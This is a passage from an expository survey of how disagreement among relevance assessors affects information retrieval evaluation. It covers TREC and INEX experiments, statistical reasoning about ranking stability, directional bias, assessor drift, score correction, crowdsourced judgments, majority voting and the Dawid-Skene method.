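Trotman and Jenkinson went further and mixed the assessors document by document. They did this because judging a topic for INEX, an evaluation of searching within structured documents, took nearly seven hours, and the participants had to do it themselves. If several people could share a topic, a class of students might judge it in an hour.

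In *IR Evaluation Using Multiple Assessors per Topic* (2007), Trotman and Jenkinson used 15 topics from INEX 2006, each with three to five assessors who had judged the same documents. The assessors disagreed about 221 of the 1,471 documents. For each of 10,000 synthetic judgment sets, they picked an assessor at random for every document, ranked the 64 runs, and compared the ranking with the one from the baseline assessors. The mean Spearman correlation was 0.986, and none was below 0.95. These correlations can't be compared with Voorhees's taus, because Spearman's coefficient is usually higher for the same pair of rankings.

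The swap rates are more informative. The average chance that two runs would swap order fell below 5% once their baseline scores differed by between 0.02 and 0.03, and it was essentially zero above 0.05. Among closer pairs the chance varied widely, reaching 99% for one pair. Nearly every mixture of assessors reversed the baseline order of that pair, so the baseline assessors were the exception.

Ten of the 45 pairs among the top ten runs had more than a 5% chance of swapping. Trotman and Jenkinson note that a t-test found no significant difference between the runs in any of these ten pairs, and conclude that swaps occurred only where the systems did not really differ. But with 15 topics the test found a significant difference in only six of the 45 pairs, so it could easily have missed real differences among the others. It is safer to conclude that 15 topics were too few to separate most of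 the best runs, whoever made the relevance judgments.

Mixing different assessors' judgments within a topic is also a less demanding test than replacing the topic's assessor. An assessor who interprets the topic unusually narrowly judges only some of its documents, so the other assessors' judgments dilute the effect.

### Why the order holds

Voorhees considered three explanations that Lesk and Salton had offered for their own result: scores are averaged over topics, assessors disagree mostly about borderline documents, and the measures depend mainly on the relative positions of relevant and non-relevant documents. She attributed the stability largely to averaging.

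Take two systems, X and Y, and let d_t be the difference between their scores on topic t. Split it into two parts:

$$d_t = \delta_t + e_t$$

Here δ_t is the true difference on the topic, meaning the average one would get from everyone who might reasonably have judged it. The judge effect e_t is whatever the particular assessor adds or takes away. Over n topics, the difference between the two systems' mean scores is

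$$\bar{d} = \bar{\delta} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t$$

If the judge effects are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of s, the last term has a standard deviation of s/√n. If s is 0.10 and there are 50 topics, the judges add a typical error of 0.10/7.07, or about 0.014, to the difference between the means. A true difference of 0.05 is 3.5 times as large as that error, so the wrong system comes out ahead in about one of every 5,000 judgment sets. A true difference of 0.01 is smaller than the error, so the wrong system comes out ahead 24% of the time.

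The same calculation for other numbers of topics, assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution, gives these chances of a wrong order:

| Topics | Error of the mean difference | True difference 0.01 | True difference 0.02 | True difference 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 46% | 42% | 31% |
| 7 | 0.038 | 40% | 30% | 9% |
| 50 | 0.014 | 24% | 8% | 0.02% |
| 200 | 0.007 | 8% | 0.2% | Practically zero |

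The row for seven topics corresponds to Wallis and Thom's experiment. The percentages show how often one judgment set contradicts the true order. Two judgment sets contradict each other more often because each has its own errors. For a true difference of 0.01, they do so about 36% of the time.

The 0.10 is only an illustration, but the INEX results suggest it is a reasonable size. If swaps fall to 5% at a difference of about 0.025, the error of the mean is roughly 0.015. Multiplying that by the square root of 15 topics gives a judge effect of about 0.06 per topic. The effect is probably larger where a single person judges the whole topic.

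The calculation also explains how scores can change a lot while the ranking stays the same. Generous assessors may raise the scores of X and Y by similar amounts. Subtracting one score from the other cancels this shared increase, so e_t includes only the part of an assessor's opinion that affects the two systems differently. Voorhees found that when a judgment set gave one system a relatively high score, it usually did the same for the rest.

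Borderline documents help keep that part small. In the re-analysis of TREC-4 and TREC-6, the chance of disagreement depended strongly on how highly the systems had ranked a document. If the first assessor accepted a document that many systems placed near the top, a second assessor almost always accepted it too. If the accepted document was far down the rankings, the second assessor was as likely to reject it as to accept it. This supports Lesk and Salton's explanation, except that the second assessor very often accepted highly ranked documents that the first had rejected. Such documents were rare, but the measures are most sensitive to the top of the rankings, so averaging is still needed.

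### What the averaging argument assumes

The argument depends mostly on the assumptions that judge effects are independent from topic to topic and that they favour neither system on average.

Independence is doubtful when the same person judges several topics. If the 14 assessors had shared the 48 topics equally, each would have been the main assessor for three or four. In the worst case, each person would shift the difference between X and Y in the same direction on all of their topics. The average would then have an error of 0.027, as if there were only 14 topics, and a true difference of 0.05 would come out in the wrong order 3% of the time. This risk is still small, but it is about 150 times the risk under full independence. Voorhees's random mixing could not fully reveal such a pattern, because it mixed each person's topics with other people's.

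The second assumption matters more. If assessors favour X by an average of 0.02, adding topics does not remove that bias from the mean. If Y is truly better by 0.01, X will appear better by 0.01 on average, and more topics will only make that wrong result more consistent.

In a simulation in *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth*, errors that affected all systems alike changed the ranking of systems less than errors related to the systems' own results, even though they distorted the scores more. The researchers first flipped TREC-4 relevance judgments at random, at the rates at which the first new assessor had disagreed with the topic's author. Scores fell to half their proper level or less, but the ranking had a tau of about 0.91 with the ranking from the new assessor's real judgments. The researchers then made the chance of a flip depend on how highly the systems had ranked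 each document. This modeled human disagreement more accurately, and the simulated scores were much closer to the real ones. But tau fell to between 0.85 and 0.87, because documents that many systems ranked highly tended to stay or become relevant, which favored systems that resembled the majority.

### Limits of the result

Voorhees holds that scores from different TREC collections, such as TREC-7 and TREC-8, can't be compared directly because both the topics and the assessors differ. A system that scores 0.30 one year and 0.35 the next has not necessarily improved.

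The result also doesn't guarantee anything about a single topic. In the first row of the table, the chance of a wrong order is 31% even when the true difference is 0.05, and real topics such as 219 can be much worse.

Having too few topics is a problem even in modern evaluations. At TREC 2022, the organisers of a track on searching in other languages had second assessors re-judge 28 combinations of topic and language. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023) reports taus of 0.83 to 0.88 for Chinese. For the other languages, taus were as low as about 0.62 for measures that emphasise the top of the ranking, and about 0.50 for recall. The 28 combinations were divided among the languages, so the averages for each were taken over very few topics. The organisers cautiously concluded that the order of systems "may not change much" with a different assessor.

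The most common difficulty in practice is comparing systems with similar scores, since much research consists of small improvements to a good system. Trotman and Jenkinson, citing work by Voorhees and Buckley, suggest that a difference in mean average precision below 0.05 is too small to be meaningful. The choice of topics also adds error, because another 50 topics would have suited the systems differently. Swaps between close systems are therefore less of an objection to using one assessor, and a researcher who reports a gain of 0.01 on 50 topics has reason to doubt it because both the choice of assessor and the choice of topics could have affected the result.

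A stricter definition of relevance can also weaken the protection. *Evaluation by Highly Relevant Documents* (Voorhees, 2001) found that counting only highly relevant pages changed the order of systems. Assessors for TREC-9's web track had judged pages on three grades and picked the best page for each topic. They often disagreed about the best page, and results based on their choices varied widely from one assessor to another. Voorhees attributes instability partly to the small number of highly relevant documents. With a single best page, one assessor's choice decides a system's whole score on a topic, so differences between assessors have a much larger effect, and 50 topics may no longer be enough to average it away. Part of the change in order may therefore have been noise. Voorhees's remedy was discounted cumulative gain, which also counts the less relevant pages.

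Researchers now use Voorhees's result as a standard for replacing human assessors altogether. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) compares relevance judgments from a judge model called Jev with reference judgments. On two collections, the system rankings from the two sets of judgments had taus of 0.90 to 0.93, which the paper counts as meeting Voorhees's threshold of 0.9 for equivalent rankings. This is good evidence that Jev would rank those systems in much the same order as the reference judgments, but weaker evidence that it is interchangeable with a human assessor. A judge model that consistently favours one kind of system could reach 0.9 on one group of systems and fall well below it on another that includes that kind.

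## When assessors err in one direction

The averaging that keeps TREC's rankings stable does not remove directional error, which consistently favours one system or one kind of system.

In the earlier example, system X is truly better than system Y by 0.05, and random disagreement adds a typical error of 0.014 over 50 topics. If the assessors also undervalue X by 0.03 on average, X's expected measured lead falls to 0.02, and the chance of a wrong order rises to about 8%. Using 200 topics halves the random error, but the expected measured lead stays at 0.02.

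| Directional error against X | Expected lead of X | Wrong order, 50 topics | Wrong order, 200 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.02% | Practically zero |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 8% | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.06 | −0.01 | 76% | 92% |

The last row shows how a shared bias, the problem behind Harter's objection, can look like reliability. With 200 topics, two groups of assessors who both undervalue X by 0.06 would agree on the order about 85% of the time, and the order they agreed on would nearly always be wrong.

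### Topic authors, other experts and non-experts

People who don't know a subject may well misjudge the same documents, so lack of expertise could cause directional error. *Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared three classes of assessor. "Gold" assessors had written the topics and were experts in the search task. "Silver" assessors were experts who had not written the topics, and "bronze" assessors were neither experts nor topic authors.

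They used a collection built around CSIRO, Australia's national research agency. According to *The CSIRO enterprise search test collection* (2007), the collection's search tasks came from the work of CSIRO's science communicators, who handle the agency's public information. The bronze assessors, who were TREC participants, judged 50 topics, and the gold assessors judged 33 of those.

Agreement between the three groups was low. Bailey and colleagues also found small but consistent differences in system scores and rankings between the judgment sets. They conclude that bronze assessors "may not be able to substitute" for experts, because the relative performance of the systems changed.

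NIST's record of the same paper, listed under Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008), has a milder abstract, which describes test collections as "somewhat robust" to such changes and says bronze assessors may be able to stand in for experts, with some caution. Both versions report the same small differences and describe gold assessors as preferable, so they seem to differ only on how much instability is acceptable. Someone choosing between two good systems should probably follow the stricter conclusion.

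Topic authors make mistakes too. In *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, Sakai, Tao and colleagues (2023) wrote 50 web-search topics and judged all 10,333 pooled documents. A group of professional labellers and a group of students then judged the same documents. The topic authors accepted 31% as relevant, the professional labellers 36% and the students 46%.

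When the topic authors went back to documents that only the outsiders had accepted, they decided that almost half were relevant after all. They knew these documents were in dispute, which may have made them more generous the second time. Even so, a good part of what looked like excessive generosity by the non-experts was probably error in the topic authors' first judgments.

The order in which assessors see documents can also produce directional error. An earlier study summarised by Sakai and colleagues compared a random order with one that put documents first if many systems had ranked them highly. Assessors who saw the second order tended to favour these popular documents. Sakai and colleagues consider this useful because popular documents help to score new systems that did not contribute to the pool. However, it would disadvantage an unusual system that finds good documents the others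 miss, and would do so across many topics.

### Strict and liberal assessors

Carterette and Soboroff (2010), in *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, studied what happens when some assessors make large, systematic errors. They used the methods of TREC's Million Query track, which collected only a few judgments for each of hundreds of topics. Spreading the judgments over many topics makes sense because differences between topics are the largest source of variation in these experiments, but it leaves each topic with few correct judgments to offset a wrong one.

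*Further Insights on Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments* (Goldberg, Trotman and colleagues, 2018) lists optimistic, pessimistic, lazy and unenthusiastic types of simulated assessor. It reports that the pessimist gave the best results overall, even though systems scored lower than they did with optimists. *Document Features Predicting Assessor Disagreement* (Chandar, Webber and Carterette, 2013) describes the overly liberal or careless assessor as the one who adds considerable noise to comparisons of systems.

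Accepting too many documents distorts scores more than accepting too few, probably because relevant documents are rare. Suppose an assessor judges 40 documents for a topic and four are relevant. A strict assessor who misses half of the relevant ones accepts two documents, both relevant. A liberal assessor who finds all four but also accepts one in six of the other 36 accepts ten documents, six of them irrelevant. The liberal assessor has a lower error rate, one in six irrelevant documents compared with one in two relevant ones, yet most of the documents that systems get credit for returning are irrelevant.

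TREC's regular assessors were also liberal, accepting any document with a relevant piece in it, and the system rankings based on their judgments were stable. But a marginally relevant document is at least about the topic, so a good system has some reason to rank it above unrelated ones. A document that an assessor accepts carelessly may have nothing to do with the topic. Strict assessors can also distort the rankings if they mostly reject one kind of document, such as long or technical ones, because the systems that find those documents will score lower.

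Carterette and Soboroff conclude that "averages are robust" but that assessor errors can have a large effect on rankings. They most likely mean that errors which raise some systems' scores and lower others' can cancel out in the average but still change the ranking. For example, if four systems truly score 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 and 0.23, and assessor errors add 0.02 to the first two scores and subtract 0.02 from the others, the average stays at 0.215 but four of the six pairs change order. In Voorhees's experiments, by contrast, the scores mostly rose and fell together.

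### Assessors who contradict themselves

Comparing two assessors can't show which of them made a mistake, or whether either did. Duplicate documents are a better check, because an assessor should judge two copies of the same text the same way. Pools contain many duplicates because news agencies resend stories and websites mirror one another.

In *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011) searched eight years of TREC pools for pairs of nearly identical documents. They counted only pairs in which the assessor had judged at least one document relevant. TREC's files record the order in which assessors judged documents, so the number of documents between the two members of a pair roughly indicates the time between the two decisions.

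| Collection | Pairs judged inconsistently | Average distance, inconsistent pairs | Average distance, consistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-1 to TREC-3 (news) | 15% | 79 | 64 |
| TREC-6 (news) | 16% | 133 | 32 |
| TREC-7 and TREC-8 (news) | 19% | 83 | 61 |
| wt10g (web) | 17% | 457 | 207 |
| gov2 (US government web) | 19% | 213 | 131 |

A consistent pair contains two accepted copies and an inconsistent pair only one, so the counts imply that an assessor who accepted one copy rejected the other about 8% to 10% of the time. Two different people disagree much more often, but a difference of opinion can't explain why one assessor judged the same document differently. Most of these inconsistencies concerned borderline documents. When assessors on the web collections could choose between three grades, 72% to 82% of the inconsistent pairs had one copy marked not relevant and the other partially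 relevant.

*Relatively Relevant*, an earlier paper by Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin (2010), argues that an assessor's standard drifts as the work goes on. If assessors only made occasional slips, the distance between two copies of a document would not affect whether they judged them the same way. But inconsistent pairs were further apart in every collection in the table, although the difference was not statistically significant for TREC-1 to TREC-3 or for TREC-7 and TREC-8. Assessors were also more consistent when they had seen similar documents between the two copies, which may have reminded them of their earlier decision.

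An assessor's previous judgment also affects the next one. In gov2, assessors who had rejected a document accepted a second copy of it 3% of the time overall, but 8% of the time if they had just accepted some other document. *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model–Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) reports that judge models' earlier relevance judgments also influence their later ones, and that prompting a model to take on certain personalities, such as one high in openness, reduced the effect.

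The University of Waterloo team's judgments for TREC-6 were inconsistent on only 8% of duplicate pairs, half the rate for NIST's. Scholer and colleagues take this as a sign that Waterloo's method, alternating between searching and judging, is more accurate. But search results tend to put copies close together, so Waterloo's assessors probably saw both copies within a short time. Their standard could have drifted as much as that of NIST's assessors without making their judgments of duplicates as inconsistent.

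To test whether drift affects rankings, Sanderson and colleagues split each gov2 topic's relevant documents into those judged early and those judged late. They ranked 60 runs with each half, and the two rankings had a tau of 0.493. Having fewer relevant documents lowers tau by itself, so the fair comparison is with random halves, which gave an average tau of 0.752.

Scholer and colleagues repeated the test using only HTML web pages and automatic runs. Tau rose to 0.609, still below the lowest value from 1,000 random splits (0.764). Across eight TREC evaluations, tau ranged from 0.40 to 0.70. In TREC-8, only three systems ranked in the top ten under both halves.

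Drift is unlikely to be the whole explanation. NIST sorted the pools by document number, so in the news collections the early half came largely from sources such as the Associated Press and the late half from others such as the Los Angeles Times. A system could be better at searching some sources than others. On the TREC-9 web collection, where this problem doesn't arise, the early and late halves disagreed no more than random halves did. The gov2 result is harder to dismiss, though Scholer and colleagues could not fully explain it.

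Drift and document order can also combine to produce a directional error. If most assessors become stricter towards the end of a pool, documents at the end are judged less relevant on every topic, and the systems that are good at finding them score lower. Shuffling the documents separately for each topic would turn much of this error into random disagreement, which averaging can reduce.

### Correcting scores for known error rates

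When a reliable assessor has re-judged a sample, researchers can estimate how often the cheaper assessors are wrong and adjust the scores. Goldberg, Trotman and colleagues (2017), in *Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments*, developed a method for this at eBay. Suppose a system's true precision is p, and bronze assessors accept a share a of the relevant documents and reject a share b of the non-relevant ones. The precision q that they measure is

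$$q = pa + (1-p)(1-b)$$

The first term counts relevant documents that they accept, and the second counts non-relevant ones that they accept by mistake. Solving for p gives the corrected score:

$$p = \frac{q - 1 + b}{a + b - 1}$$

If p is 0.4, a is 0.9 and b is 0.8, the bronze assessors will measure a precision of 0.48. Goldberg and colleagues simulated 10,000 experiments of 50 queries each with these values. The usual 95% confidence interval contained the true precision 5% of the time. An interval based on the corrected score, which also allowed for uncertainty about a and b, contained it 95% of the time.

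The formula also shows when assessor error can reverse the order of two systems. If a and b are the same for both, subtracting one measured precision from the other gives

$$q_X - q_Y = (a + b - 1)(p_X - p_Y)$$

With the same rates as before, X's true lead of 0.05 shrinks to 0.035. But if X has a true precision of 0.45 and Y 0.40, and the assessors recognise only 80% of X's relevant documents while they still recognise 90% of Y's, X measures 0.47 and Y 0.48. So an assessor can make many mistakes without reversing the expected order, as long as the error rates are the same for both systems. Correcting the scores with one shared pair of rates doesn't help when the rates differ.

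Goldberg and colleagues applied the method to two samples of eBay search results collected ten days apart. Measured precision in the top three results rose from 0.626 to 0.6385. An ordinary significance test gave a p-value of 0.011, meaning that a difference this large would be unlikely if nothing had changed. An in-house expert then re-judged 143 results, which gave estimates of 0.729 for a, the share of relevant results judged relevant, and 0.798 for b, the share of irrelevant results judged irrelevant. The corrected precisions were 0.805 and 0.828, and the p-value rose to 0.841, so Goldberg and colleagues concluded that the change was an illusion.

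That conclusion is too strong. They used one estimate of a and b for both samples but treated the errors in the two corrected scores as independent. If the rates were the same in both samples, an error in estimating them would move both scores together and mostly cancel in the difference. Allowing for this gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the change would still be significant.

A better reason to doubt the improvement is that the second sample may have had different judges. If they accepted 74.5% of relevant results instead of 72.9%, that would explain the whole increase. To test this, an expert would need to re-judge a separate set of results from each sample, and many more than 143 of them.

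Goldberg and colleagues also used the CSIRO judgments to compare the two runs with the highest precision in the top 20 results. Of the re-judged documents that gold assessors considered relevant, bronze assessors had accepted 17 of 38 (45%) in one run and 14 of 50 (28%) in the other. Such a difference in error rates could reverse the order of two runs, though with so few documents it could easily be due to chance. Goldberg and colleagues calculated that distinguishing the two runs would take 569,154 queries.

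The exact number means little, because the estimated error rates cannot be right for these runs as a whole. For the first run, they imply that bronze assessors accepted 45% of relevant documents and 18% of non-relevant ones. At those rates, the assessors would have accepted at most 45% of its top 20, but they accepted 52.7%. The correction formula therefore returns an impossible precision of 1.30 for this run, and 3.68 for the other. The method depends on a representative sample, but the re-judged documents were evidently not typical of the top 20.

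Graded judgments require an error rate for every combination of grades, and Goldberg and colleagues extend their formula to that case. Demeester and Develder (2015) build disagreement into the measure. They model how assessors' grades relate to what different users would accept, from those satisfied only with top results to those who want anything marginally relevant. This seems sensible where disagreement reflects different needs, because a correction that treats one gold assessor as the truth would count every such difference as a mistake.

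Another repair is to account for differences between assessors in the significance test. Standard tests treat the topics as a sample from a larger population but hold the assessor fixed. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* proposes letting both vary. A second assessor re-judges 20 accepted and 20 rejected documents per topic, and the researchers use the results to model how disagreement depends on a document's position in the rankings. They generate many plausible judgment sets from the model and include that variation in the test.

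The small samples were enough for this model. On TREC-4, the tau between its simulated rankings and the second assessor's real ranking was 0.867, the same as when all the re-judged documents were used. For the simpler model, which flips judgments regardless of position, tau fell from 0.919 to 0.779. But both models can learn only from disagreements between the two assessors, so the test cannot detect an error that both assessors share.

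## Relevance judgments from crowd workers

Checking how reliable one assessor is requires judgments from others, and professional assessors are expensive. From about 2008, researchers bought relevance judgments from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through websites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Alonso, Rose and Stewart proposed this in *Crowdsourcing for relevance evaluation* (2008). Many workers would each judge a few documents, replacing a small group of assessors who each judged thousands. This was cheap enough for researchers to buy several judgments of every document. But the workers had not written the topics, usually had little training, and earned more per hour if they read less.

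Crowd workers can be much cheaper than experts. In *Examining the Limits of Crowdsourcing for Relevance Assessment*, Clough, Sanderson and colleagues (2013) compared two search engines at the UK National Archives on 48 popular queries. An expert employee judged 96 pages of results in about three hours, at a cost of $106. Crowd workers judged the same pages almost ten times over for $43. Each judgment of a page cost about five cents from the crowd workers, who earned less than a dollar an hour, and $1.10 from the expert.

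Alonso and Mizzaro (2009), in *Can we get rid of TREC assessors?*, tested the idea on one TREC topic, about the space program, with 29 documents and ten workers per document. They ran the task five times, rewriting the instructions as they went. Workers accepted a document 91% of the time when TREC's assessor had accepted it and 49% of the time when the assessor had rejected it. Alonso and Mizzaro reread the four documents on which the workers had contradicted TREC, sided with the workers on three, and concluded that the workers were as good as experts. Their figures don't support that conclusion, because even if those three were documents the assessor had rejected and every worker had accepted, workers still accepted the other rejected documents about 35% of the time.

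TREC first tried crowd workers in 2010, to judge news stories in its blog track. Ounis (2011) and colleagues at the University of Glasgow found them an effective alternative to specialists. In 2011 TREC added a Crowdsourcing Track. Spammers, who click through tasks without reading, were already a major concern. In NIST's *Proceedings* (2011) for the track, a Microsoft team says it designed its tasks to attract as few spammers as possible, because earlier research had found that task design and workers' locations affected quality.

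For *Repeatable and Reliable Search System Evaluation using Crowdsourcing* (2011), Blanco, Halpin and colleagues checked workers by hiding two documents with known answers in every batch of twelve. In their first experiment they rejected 5% of the work, from three workers who had answered at random or given the same answer every time. When they repeated the experiment six months later, they rejected 54%, all from 14 workers.

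### Agreement on documents and on rankings

After removing spammers, Blanco and colleagues had grades from three workers for each of 4,209 search results, on a three-point scale. The researchers then graded the same results themselves, as experts. Kappa was 0.36 among the workers, 0.56 among the experts and about 0.41 between the workers and the experts. The workers were also more generous, with the two groups of workers calling 62% and 59% of the results irrelevant, compared with 68% for the experts.

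Despite this, the experts and both groups of workers ranked the six systems in the same order by mean average precision. The order was less secure than the perfect match suggests, because the fourth system's lead over the fifth was 0.04 with the first group of workers and only 0.01 with the second. Blanco and colleagues also compared only the best run from each team, which left out variants of the same system, the pairs most likely to swap places.

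At the National Archives, too, the workers and the expert preferred the same search engine, but the workers saw a much smaller difference. The better engine led by 3.04 points of discounted cumulative gain under the expert's judgments and by 1.08 under the workers'. Workers rated how satisfied they would be with the two engines' results at 4.18 and 4.08 on a five-point scale, while the expert gave 3.90 and 2.60. Clough and colleagues doubted that workers could choose between two good engines. This seems right, since the lead under the workers' judgments was only about a third as large as under the expert's, and workers could easily miss a small difference.

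Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues ran the largest of these ranking tests in *Crowd vs. Expert* (2018). They took 100 documents for each of the 50 topics in TREC's 2014 Web Track and had five workers judge each one. The workers had to justify their answer by copying two or three sentences from the document. Their majority vote agreed with NIST on 80% of the documents. Ranking the systems by the crowd's judgments and by NIST's judgments of the same documents gave a tau of 0.947 between the two rankings. With 29 runs, that means the rankings disagreed on the order of about 11 of the 406 pairs of runs.

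For comparison, the researchers reversed 20% of NIST's judgments at random, which produces as much disagreement as the workers did but spreads it randomly across documents. Average tau fell to 0.882, or about 24 swapped pairs. The workers' actual judgments caused less than half as many swaps, presumably because they tended to disagree with NIST about documents that hardly affect the scores, as Lesk and Salton's assessors had done.

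The choice of measure can change this result. In a companion paper, *Mix and Match*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) scored the runs with bpref, which ignores unjudged documents. They had to replace 15% to 20% of the crowd's judgments with NIST's before tau reached 0.9, even though they started with the topics where agreement was worst. On an older collection with a less accurate crowd, they had to replace 55%. *Crowdsourcing for Book Search Evaluation* (2011) found that different versions of the crowd task gave dramatically different rankings by measures that count only the top ten results, especially when quality controls were weak, but had less effect on rankings by mean average precision and bpref.

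### Majority voting

When several workers judge the same document, the simplest way to combine their judgments is to take the majority's answer. Suppose three workers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time.

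If all the workers misjudge the same 30% of documents, voting doesn't improve accuracy. Real crowds are probably somewhere between this case and one where workers' errors are independent. Suppose 20% of the documents are misleading, perhaps because they repeat the topic's words without answering it. Workers judge only 30% of these correctly, but 80% of the others, so each worker is still right 70% of the time.

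| Workers voting | Independent mistakes | 20% misleading documents | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.0% | 70% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.6% | 70% |
| 101 | Nearly 100% | 80% | 70% |

With misleading documents, accuracy levels off at 80% as the crowd grows, because one worker wrongly accepts 70% of those documents and a vote among 101 workers accepts nearly all of them. Voting removes random disagreement but makes errors in one direction more consistent, which gives systems that return misleading documents an advantage on topic after topic.

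In the 2014 Web Track judgments, crowd workers tended to disagree with NIST on the same documents. Kutlu and colleagues report how many of the five workers agreed with NIST on each document, which implies that a single worker agreed 73% of the time. A majority vote of five independent workers with that rate of agreement would match NIST 88% of the time, but the actual vote matched only 80% of the time. All five workers contradicted NIST on 2% of the documents, about 14 times as often as they would have if their disagreements were independent. NIST may have been wrong on some of these documents, but that would not make the workers' disagreements with it independent.

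This may also be why Blanco and colleagues found a clear benefit from using three workers instead of one but comparatively little from adding more.

### Estimating each worker's error rates

A majority vote counts a careless worker as much as a careful one. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each person's error rates from the answers alone, without any known correct ones. For relevant or not relevant judgments, it estimates two rates for each worker j: a_j, the share of relevant documents that the worker accepts, and b_j, the share of non-relevant documents that the worker rejects. It works as follows:

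1. For each document, take the share of workers who accepted it as a first estimate of the probability that it is relevant.
2. Treat these probabilities as provisional truth and calculate every worker's a_j and b_j from them, along with ρ, the overall share of relevant documents. A document with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a relevant document and 0.2 of a non-relevant one.
3. Recalculate each document's probability, giving more weight to workers with better rates.
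4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The third step uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the initial odds of relevance by a factor for each worker's answer:

$$\frac{P(\text{relevant})}{P(\text{not relevant})} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\prod_{j\ \text{accepts}}\frac{a_j}{1-b_j}\prod_{j\ \text{rejects}}\frac{1-a_j}{b_j}$$

Suppose half of all documents are relevant, and two workers whose a_j and b_j are both 0.6 accept a document that a worker with 0.9 for both rejects. The odds of relevance are (0.6/0.4)² × (0.1/0.9) = 0.25, so the probability of relevance is 0.2. A majority vote would accept the document, but Dawid and Skene's method rejects it. A spammer who accepts everything has an a_j of 1 and a b_j of 0, which multiplies the odds by 1, so the spammer's answers have no effect.

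The method still assumes that workers' mistakes are independent among documents with the same true label. If most workers accept any page that contains the topic's words, their agreement will make them look accurate, and a worker who reads carefully will get a low weight. Test documents with known answers can expose this shared mistake if they include irrelevant pages that contain the topic's words. Blanco and colleagues used test documents that were obviously relevant or obviously irrelevant, which can catch spammers but not workers who make honest mistakes.

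### Crowd workers accept too much

*Mix and Match* compares both ways of combining judgments with NIST's judgments on two collections. One is the 2014 Web Track set. The other comes from TREC's 2009 Million Query track, for which workers re-judged 3,277 documents that NIST had already judged. TREC later used these judgments in its Crowdsourcing Track. The table shows how the documents divide up:

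| Collection and method | Both accept | Only NIST accepts | Only crowd accepts | Both reject | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, majority vote | 44% | 10% | 25% | 21% | 65% |
| 2009, Dawid-Skene | 41% | 13% | 17% | 29% | 70% |
| 2014, majority vote | 39% | 6% | 14% | 41% | 80% |
| 2014, Dawid-Skene | 37% | 8% | 11% | 44% | 81% |

The 65% agreement with NIST is only 11 points above the 54% that a worker would have reached by accepting every document. Kappa on the 2009 collection was about 0.3 with majority voting and 0.4 with Dawid-Skene. On the 2014 collection it was about 0.6 with either method. *Mix and Match* attributes the larger gain from Dawid-Skene in 2009 to greater differences in reliability between workers. Weighting workers makes little difference when they are about equally reliable.

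When the crowd disagreed with NIST, it was usually by accepting a document that NIST had rejected. With majority voting, the crowd accepted 54% of the documents that NIST had rejected in 2009 and 25% in 2014, but rejected only 19% and 13% of those NIST had accepted. Dawid-Skene reduced the excess acceptances but rejected a few more documents that NIST considered relevant. *Mix and Match* suggests that non-experts lean towards "relevant" when in doubt.

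Errors like these shrink the measured differences between systems. If NIST's judgments are correct and the crowd's error rates are the same for both systems, the measured difference in precision is the true difference multiplied by a + b − 1, the factor from eBay's correction method. For the 2009 majority vote, this factor is 0.81 + 0.46 − 1 = 0.27, so a true lead of 0.05 appears as 0.014. Dawid-Skene raises the factor to 0.39, and for the 2014 crowd it is about 0.6 with either method. With measured leads this small, researchers would need many more topics to be sure which system is better.

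### Checking the experts

All these figures treat NIST's judgments as correct. *Crowd vs. Expert* tested this assumption by having two of its own researchers re-judge 200 documents on which the crowd's vote and NIST had disagreed. They judged each document separately before seeing anyone else's answer, then settled their differences. They disagreed with NIST on 48.5% of the documents, but in a little under half of those cases they thought NIST's judgment was also reasonable.

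Some of NIST's judgments were clearly wrong. For a topic asking for the website of the Wilson's Disease Association, the assessor accepted a page that was not the website. Other judgments depended on interpretation. The assessor for a topic on folk remedies for a sore throat seems to have rejected home and herbal remedies, and the researchers sided with the crowd on eight of the nine disputed documents they read. But the assessor may not have made an error, because they may have had a narrower idea of folk remedies than the one-sentence topic conveyed.

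After adjusting for how they chose the 200 documents, the researchers estimated that they would disagree with NIST on 47% of all the disputed documents. If NIST and the crowd were right whenever they agreed, NIST's judgments would be about 91% accurate and the crowd's about 89%. The researchers did not re-judge the documents on which both agreed, so the true figures could be lower. Even so, the comparison suggests that much of the crowd's 20% disagreement with NIST did not come from errors by the crowd.

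The copied sentences also revealed problems that don't show up in a vote. In 11.5% of all judgments, the sentences came from a different document. Of the individual judgments the researchers sampled and agreed with, 27% seemed right only by accident, because the worker's reason did not support the answer.

In the study by Sakai and colleagues, the topic authors reversed almost half of their disputed rejections (102 of 218). These reversals were spread across 20 of the 23 topics involved. For many of the documents they later called highly relevant, the topic authors noted that they didn't know how they had missed them.

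The same study suggests that an assessor's care can matter more than having written the topic. The professional labellers spent 41 seconds on each document, the topic authors 26 and the students 21. On the 25 topics where everyone had seen documents in the same order, system rankings by nDCG based on the professionals' judgments correlated with those based on the topic authors' judgments at a tau of 0.74, compared with 0.49 for the students. The two groups were much closer in their agreement with the topic authors on individual documents, with kappas of 0.53 and 0.44. Both taus are uncertain because there were only 18 runs, but the professionals' judgments also produced more consistent rankings between random halves of the topics than the topic authors' judgments did.

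*Considering assessor agreement in IR evaluation* (Maddalena, Roitero and colleagues, 2017) studied how agreement among workers depends on the topic and how it relates to the quality of their judgments. Researchers often take agreement as a sign of quality, but according to the paper, nobody had tested this systematically. It also proposed a measure of system performance that uses all the judgments of a document instead of reducing them to one.

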